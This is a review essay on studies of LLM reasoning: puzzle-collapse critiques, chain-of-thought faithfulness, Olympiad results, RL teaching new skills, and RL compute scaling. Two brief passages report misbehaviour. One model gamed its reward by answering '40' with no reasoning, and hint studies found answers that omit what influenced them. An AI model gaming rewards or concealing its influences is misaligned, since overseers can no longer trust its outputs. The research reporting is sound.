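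In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching and expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But their own formula for the chance of success, p to the power 2ⁿ − 1, falls abruptly as n grows for any imperfect model.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. Marcus noted in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved just under 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none of the eight-disc ones. With a constant error rate, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 64%.

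*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) also found that a constant error rate fits badly. It attributes the errors to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In its model, small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text and cause errors only after they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. With two adjustable numbers per model and task, the paper's formula fits most of its results from R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models on eight tasks.

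### Giving the model the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that this was why the team considered the models' process "not logical and intelligent".

One objection is that the models already knew the algorithm, so giving it to them would not help much. When Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

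Apple's team answered by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. The model still had to do the search, so this was a poor test of whether it can follow instructions.

Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner test. Their prompt gave a rule for choosing which disc to move: write the move's number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, where that 1 is in third place, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also shuffled the discs' labels so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

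Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning altogether. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many common words, then a sequence of those words, and asked for the sum. They measured the longest sequence a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
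| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake per 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even a few steps without a chain of thought.

The same study tested what happens after a mistake by inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. Ordinary models then made more mistakes, and larger size did not reduce this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected. This bears directly on LeCun's argument about compounding errors, since it suggests that reasoning models lack one of the ways that errors lead to more errors. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that the models may not look back at their earlier answers.

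Both groups conclude that the puzzles show failures of execution, not reasoning. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Apple's team counts reliable execution as part of reasoning. Apple's finding that models can't dependably carry out a long procedure still holds despite the objections, at least for the models of 2025, but it doesn't establish that there is a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

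### River crossings that nobody could make

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had tested such cases and scored every answer as a failure. Apple left them out of the revised paper and replied that the models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. So size alone doesn't make a puzzle hard for these models.

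Familiarity with a puzzle may matter too. Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth crossing in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. This is the part of their paper that best supports the older critique that models depend on their training data.

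### Reruns and later models

Several groups tested whether models do better on the Tower of Hanoi when they solve it one or a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still failed from about eight discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one move at a time and see the result. Both failed earlier than when they wrote out the whole list of moves, often because they kept returning to the same positions. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and apparently used the versions without extended thinking for this experiment.

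A model can solve a long puzzle in small portions if a program outside the model manages them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and chooses each move by a vote among repeated model calls. It completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Although the model did not do this alone, the result shows that single moves were not what made the puzzle hard.

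Newer models can solve larger puzzles, but they still have a limit. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi with six or more discs, while GPT-5 scored 72% on a suite of hard puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

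### Whether the chain of thought explains the answer

Marcus saw the Apple paper as support for his own argument that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data, and for Kambhampati's argument that a chain of thought need not reflect how a model reached its answer. Marcus admitted that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, but said that this is why people invented computers, and that a general AI should be as reliable as a computer.

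Kambhampati's group had tested its argument in May 2025 on small transformers that learned to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a transcript of the A* search algorithm solving it, and the route. The trained models sometimes wrote an invalid transcript and then gave a correct route. The researchers then trained models on mazes paired with transcripts from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on matching transcripts, and better on some unfamiliar mazes. Earlier experiments had shown that A* transcripts helped models solve mazes, but this result makes those experiments weaker evidence that models learn to search from the transcripts.

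These were small models that had only learned to imitate text. In larger reasoning models, the content of the chain does seem to matter. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that when a check found no failure in the written reasoning, both reasoning and ordinary models got 96% to 99% of answers right. After a failure, reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a test that depends more on recognizing patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often.

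Another way to test a chain of thought is to put a misleading hint in the question and check whether the model's output mentions using it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In 11.8%, neither did. A chain of thought thus reveals more about what influenced the model than the answer does, but it is not a complete record, and Kambhampati is right that nobody should read it as one. Its incompleteness doesn't show that the text is useless to the model.

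### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs, and each problem is worth 7 points. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its model's proofs.

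Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without a proof checker. When Google DeepMind reached the silver standard a year earlier, people translated the problems into the formal language Lean, a program verified each step, and some solutions took up to three days.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI said little about their methods, and neither released its training method, so outsiders could not repeat the work as they had with R1. Google DeepMind said its model explored several possible solutions in parallel. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other multi-step problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said proofs had required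 going beyond rewards that a program can easily check. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because they are hard to check with a program.

Even critics of the models respected the result. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that successful mathematicians may list an Olympiad gold medal on their CVs all their lives.

### A long list and a short proof

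The first problem of the 2025 Olympiad shows how different an Olympiad proof is from a list of moves. It concerns a triangle of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, with n at least 3. The task is to find how many lines can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the triangle's sides, when n different lines together cover all the points.

One solution starts by counting the 3n − 3 points on the triangle's edge. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge at two points at most, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them. That is too few if n is greater than 3, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Every larger case therefore reduces to n = 3, which can be checked by hand and gives the answer 0, 1 or 3.

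The hard part is to think of counting the edge. A model can try many useless ideas first without harm, as long as it recognizes them and leaves them out of the proof. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of working and the model always knows when one has worked. After 100 ideas, it has an 87% chance of success. But if a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, it has an 8% chance of getting all 255 moves right with eight discs. Thinking longer therefore improves the odds of finding a proof, while adding discs lowers the odds of solving the puzzle. Real proofs also need exact steps, but far fewer, and a model can reread a page of argument more easily than a thousand moves.

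Marcus's critique fits these two results rather poorly. It predicts success on familiar problems and failure on new ones, yet the Tower of Hanoi is among the most familiar puzzles in computer science, and the Olympiad problems were new. They did resemble thousands of older contest problems, so a critic can still call the solutions interpolation. Progress between models may also explain some of the contrast, because Apple had not tested the two that reached the gold-medal standard.

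## Evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new procedures, from September 2025

In September 2025, Sun, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2 reported the kind of clear success that the earlier small-model studies lacked. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, they started with a 4-billion-parameter model that could not solve a certain type of programming puzzle in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly all puzzles of that type, although the researchers never showed it a solution.

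### A programming language no model had seen

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues designed to rule out similar problems having appeared in a model's pretraining data. They are based on Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010. Robots carry tapes of colors into a factory, which the player must build so that it accepts some tapes and rejects others. There are only two kinds of machine. A puller removes the first color from the tape and routes the robot according to that color. A painter adds a color to the end. Old websites showed solutions to the game only as pictures, so the researchers invented a text language for describing factories and created new puzzles.

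This small program, made up for illustration, accepts any tape of reds and blues on which a red comes somewhere before a blue:

```
START start:
  NEXT find_red
PULLER_RB find_red:
  [R] find_blue
  [B] find_red
PULLER_RB find_blue:
  [R] find_blue
  [B] end
END end
```

The first puller discards blues until it finds a red. The second discards any further reds and accepts the robot at the next blue. If the tape runs out first, the factory rejects the robot.

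The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with longer patterns such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The prompt explains the language, so the model has to learn how to write correct programs in it. The language is new, but these programs are finite-state machines, a standard textbook topic. The model learned a procedure it could not previously carry out, though it probably drew on some familiar ideas.

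The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. It failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles), so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

### From no successes to nearly all

Plain GRPO made no progress because every attempt in every group failed, which made all the advantages zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. A program that passed six of ten tests got more reward than one that passed three, although both were wrong. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. Partial credit is a poor final goal for puzzles like these because, for example, a factory that rejects every tape passes all the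 tests in which rejection is correct.

The researchers then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The flat stretch still included some successes. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.5%, about four of these would succeed, and under GRPO's formula a single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9. The warm-up had raised the success rate from practically zero to this low level, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work.

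Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly does well on new ones. The resemblance is loose, since this model was failing on its training puzzles too. Sun and colleagues think the model discovered the key strategy at the moment of the jump. Simple feedback could also produce much of the jump, because each success makes further successes more likely, and more successes strengthen the next update.

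Either way, anyone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the method didn't work. Some of the runs used to argue for sharpening lasted about 400 steps or fewer. Longer runs are expensive for academic groups. In the DELTA experiments, 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and on a second family of Manufactoria puzzles, although performance on that second family later collapsed as training continued. On a harder family, called PREPEND, the warm-up failed. Partial credit rose slightly, but no program passed all the tests.

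Training on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Puzzles about matching repeated patterns prepared the model for HAS, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a binary number did not.

### Where the new skills transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a different task, in which the model writes a program to calculate where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as those with a rotating container, a moving container, or gravity. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up.

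| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder than in training) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained skills combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special paths that repeat exactly | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. In the last group, the container rotates at a speed that makes the ball hit a side squarely every time and bounce back and forth. Sun and colleagues believe these problems require a different kind of solution. But a sufficiently accurate general simulator should solve them too, so imprecise code may explain part of the failure.

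Several of the same researchers had already run these three kinds of test in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (June 2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on problems from 40 automatic generators. The models improved noticeably on harder versions of the same problems, only a little on problems that combined skills, and hardly at all on problems that called for a new approach.

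One of the problems that called for a new approach involved counting words. In training, the models had to count the five-letter words they could make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which they could do by treating each possible number of c's separately. In the test, they had to count the n-letter words they could make from three different letters, with n − 1 copies of each. The quick solution is to count all 3ⁿ words as if the letters were unlimited, then subtract the three words that would need n copies of one letter. Training on the first method did little to help the models find the second.

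The skills in *OMEGA*'s combined problems are also harder to combine than they sound. In one case, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the two polynomials' real roots doesn't help. The solver has to work out how the two skills fit together. In the bouncing-ball programs, by contrast, the code for gravity and the code for a moving container can stay largely separate. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the better results in programming.

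### Learning to chain functions

Another experiment from September 2025 isolates the ability to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeats, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another adds the reversed string to the end, so "tihes" becomes "tihessehit". The researchers showed the model each function's code and had it work out examples. They then removed the code and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

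They then continued training in different ways, and tested the model on chains of functions that it had not practiced in this second stage.

| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Expert iteration on chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

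Reinforcement learning on chains of two also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. Expert iteration's poor result is surprising because it performed best in Havrilla and colleagues' comparison. Compared with expert iteration, reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed attempts and updates the model much more often, but the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

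On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the lead shrank with more attempts. It also shrank here on chains of one or two functions, which the starting model could usually solve given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier experiments missed new skills because they used problems the base model could already solve.

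The model's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its responses to chains of three functions ignored the chaining, for example by applying just one function. Afterward none did, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

It is less clear that chaining was new to Llama. Models like it see a lot of nested code in pretraining. The first stage then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 answers that each involved a single function, which may have trained it to use only one. Reinforcement learning may partly have restored a tendency to chain functions that fine-tuning had weakened. What the model learned was fairly general, though, since training on string functions also raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from 17% to 35%, provided it had already learned the basics of Countdown.

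*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids the uncertainty about pretraining by training a transformer from scratch on known sequences of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts helped at first, but the gains leveled off, as they had for Yuan and colleagues.

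### Why the composition experiments disagree

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the digits. The model had to compute the result of several operations on a given number in some problems, and find the original number from the result in others.

In their composition experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The model improved substantially if the examples had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the separate parts. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

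A likely explanation is that the two studies started reinforcement learning on chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three, which their model may never have completed. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. Fine-tuning on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

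Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the methods in the fine-tuning examples. Some solutions worked forward from the start of a problem and others worked backward from the end. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Methods in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

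The model that started with both methods quickly learned which one suited each type of problem. The models that started with one never developed the other, but the backward-only model improved from 39% to 96% on problems that suited its method. This improvement occurred only when the training problems were longer than those in the examples.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also concluded that the ability to compose comes from supervised examples, especially ones a model cannot solve by a shortcut. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. Their task was to write programs, so the model had to decide which functions to combine. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the prompt lists the functions in order and the model only has to carry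 them out, which is probably easier to learn.

This may also be why mathematics looks more promising in *Composition-RL* (2026) than in *OMEGA*. *Composition-RL* joined existing problems so that the answer to the first appears as a number in the second, which means these questions also set out the order of the work. Training on pairs rather than single problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

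Some evidence suggests that models can learn to find a structure themselves. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, in which the model has to decide how to arrange numbers into an expression. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements it had not practiced. It learned balanced expressions like (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled with expressions nested to the right, such as 8 − (6 / (1 + 2)).

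### The multiplicative barrier

Reinforcement learning might also make new problems solvable without teaching composition. If a solution has n independent steps, each right with probability p, the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier and uses it to explain how a small increase in p can greatly increase the chance of a correct solution.

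Suppose that training raises the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99:

| Steps | Success at 0.90 per step | Success at 0.99 per step | Chance that the weaker model succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | about 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | about 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 3% |

The same improvement in each step looks like sharpening when a problem has 20 steps and like a new ability when it has 100. With 20 steps, the weaker model would also find the solution within a few attempts. With 100, it would probably fail all 1,024 attempts, while the stronger model succeeds more than a third of the time.

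Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented algebraic systems, including one based on knitting instructions. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Accuracy on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of the accuracies on their steps (0.69 to 0.96). But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

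Whether these gains count as new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. In Wang and colleagues' example, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 17%. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row but an 8% chance of failing 1,024 times, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it could probably already solve the problem.

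However, more reliable steps can't explain everything. After reinforcement learning on single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model got about 90% of them right. If it had lacked only reliability, it should have solved about 81% of chains of two functions, but it solved fewer than 25%. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment probably already knew how to work through an expression one operation at a time, so they only needed to get better at each operation.

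### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to create the missing first successes on ordinary mathematics problems. Their method has three steps, which they carried out three times:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, to find out which ones it solves rarely or never.
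2. The researchers fine-tune it on teacher-written solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability.
3. They apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

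Because of the teacher's solutions, the gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, especially since distillation was already known to extend what small models can solve. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five is a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt. DeepSeek's earlier and slightly smaller distilled model had scored 55.5%. If the test cut off the newer model's answers or failed to read them, some of the apparent gain may come from learning to finish answers properly.

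### When new abilities appear

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "new". The table compares them, along with what gave each model its first successes.

| Study | What would count as new | Source of the first successes |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (DELTA) | Solving a family of puzzles that the model had failed in 128 attempts each | Partial credit or related puzzles |
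| Yuan and colleagues | Combining known skills to solve problems that were previously out of reach | Chains of two that the model sometimes solved |
| Wang and colleagues | Solving a problem at least one time in eight after 128 failures | Single operations |
| Cai and colleagues | Solving a problem after 256 failures | A few solutions from a teacher |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Using a method that was absent from the earlier examples | None; no new method appeared |

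By the definitions in the first four rows, reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, at least in small models. For this to happen, the model must have the necessary parts, training must include problems slightly too hard for it, and something must produce occasional successes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' definition is stricter, and nothing in these experiments clearly meets it.

Those occasional successes also have to come from the right steps. In a simplified mathematical model, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show that what matters for each step is the ratio

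P(right answer | the model takes this step) / P(right answer | it does something else)

Training reinforces the step if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. Suppose a correct first step leads to the right answer 30% of the time, because the model often makes a mistake later, while a shortcut works 40% of the time. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, so training teaches the shortcut. A starting model that made fewer mistakes later on would learn the correct step from the same problem and reward. The theory assumes that training only changes which existing skills the model selects, but under that assumption the model can still learn a correct sequence that it rarely produced before.

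*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this danger in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained the model on single problems it rarely solved, the results varied widely, and some runs left it worse than before. In one case, the model earned its reward by answering a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. Problems of medium difficulty gave the largest and most reliable gains.

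The same researchers looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those linked to deliberate reasoning. Training on medium problems strengthened features linked to both calculation and multi-step reasoning. This shows that some features became more prominent during training, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning created them. The researchers used one fixed set of features for every stage, so they could easily have missed a feature that hadn't existed before.

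## Whether gains keep growing with reinforcement learning compute, 2025 and 2026

The model in the DELTA experiment needed about 450 steps of reinforcement learning before its success rate rose sharply, so the amount of training matters. Developers can estimate the effect of more pretraining before they pay for it, but the effect of much more reinforcement learning is harder to predict. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law with the amount of computation, across several orders of magnitude. If reinforcement learning follows a similar law, companies have a second way to improve models by adding computation, which would be a good reason to call it a new paradigm. If its gains soon run out, it is closer to a finishing stage for pretrained models.

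### Curves with and without a ceiling

In its simplest form, a power law for the prediction error L is

L = k / C^b

where C is the computation and k and b are constants. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%, however much the developers have already used. Accuracy can't keep improving like this, because it can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore described it with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

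R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table compares a hypothetical sigmoid (R₀ = 25%, A = 65%, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, B = 1) with a rule that adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

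| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Same gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 78% |
| 10,000,000 | 65% | 94% |

The two agree over a hundredfold range and then diverge completely. A straight line on a logarithmic graph, like the one OpenAI published for o1's training, is therefore weak evidence of where the gains will stop.

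### A study of 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales. In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. A sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run predicted an accuracy ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed the curve closely. A power law with an adjustable ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%.

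They also tested which parts of the training method raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A loss function that limits a token's weight in the update instead of sometimes ignoring the token | Higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
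| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time between writing attempts and updating the model | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

The division is less clear than the table suggests. When the researchers combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed and most of the difference was in speed. For example, the more precise arithmetic mattered a lot in the original method but very little in the 8-billion-parameter model trained with ScaleRL. The effects of model size, attempt length and batch size are more convincing because the researchers tested them with ScaleRL. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

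The ceiling of about 65% applies to one small model making repeated passes through about 53,000 problems, so it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a second way to scale. Pretraining would also level off if developers kept the same network and the same text, and it has kept improving because they enlarged both. The study does show that developers can't expect unlimited gains from reinforcement learning compute alone, so they also need larger models or new problems.

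### Measurements from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both curves to its scores, and then trained it to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the scores of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a model trained on mathematics and programming leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

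*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of a reasoning model released in April, reported straight-line growth on a logarithmic scale in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. This is evidence from a large commercial model, but Meta measured training in steps rather than computation. Pass@16 also allows far fewer attempts than the 1,024 in Yue and colleagues' study.

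The most useful comparison with pretraining comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. Because the models were small, the researchers could vary the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. Over the range they studied, the results roughly followed

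score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where C is the reinforcement learning compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning. More pretraining data also made g larger, so the better-prepared models improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that lower pretraining loss helped its coding model too, according to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

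Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, which had a larger budget. With a small budget, it was better to keep pretraining. This supports treating reinforcement learning as a separate use of compute whose returns depend on pretraining.

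The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on which measure developers want to improve. In the larger chess models, it raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat, and additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that the model had put below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

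### The price of a tenfold increase

Even if gains continue, they may become too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's graphs to estimate how much compute they require. On the graphs published with o1, 100 times more test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI graph covering both o1 and o3 is consistent with this estimate. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

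Ord concluded that, in general, ten times more reinforcement learning compute gives about the same gain as letting the model write three times more tokens. He combined this with older estimates of the value of pretraining and guessed that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Ord also argued that most of the benefit of this training comes from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from. At equal length the reasoning model was only slightly better, but it could use chains of thought about 30 times as long well. On the trend Ord drew, using 100 times as many tokens adds 60 percentage points, so using 30 times as many adds about 44.

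Reinforcement learning still matters, because extra tokens help much less without it, as GPT-4o's small gain from majority voting showed. But the distinction between gains from training and gains from longer answers affects cost, because a company pays for training once and for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

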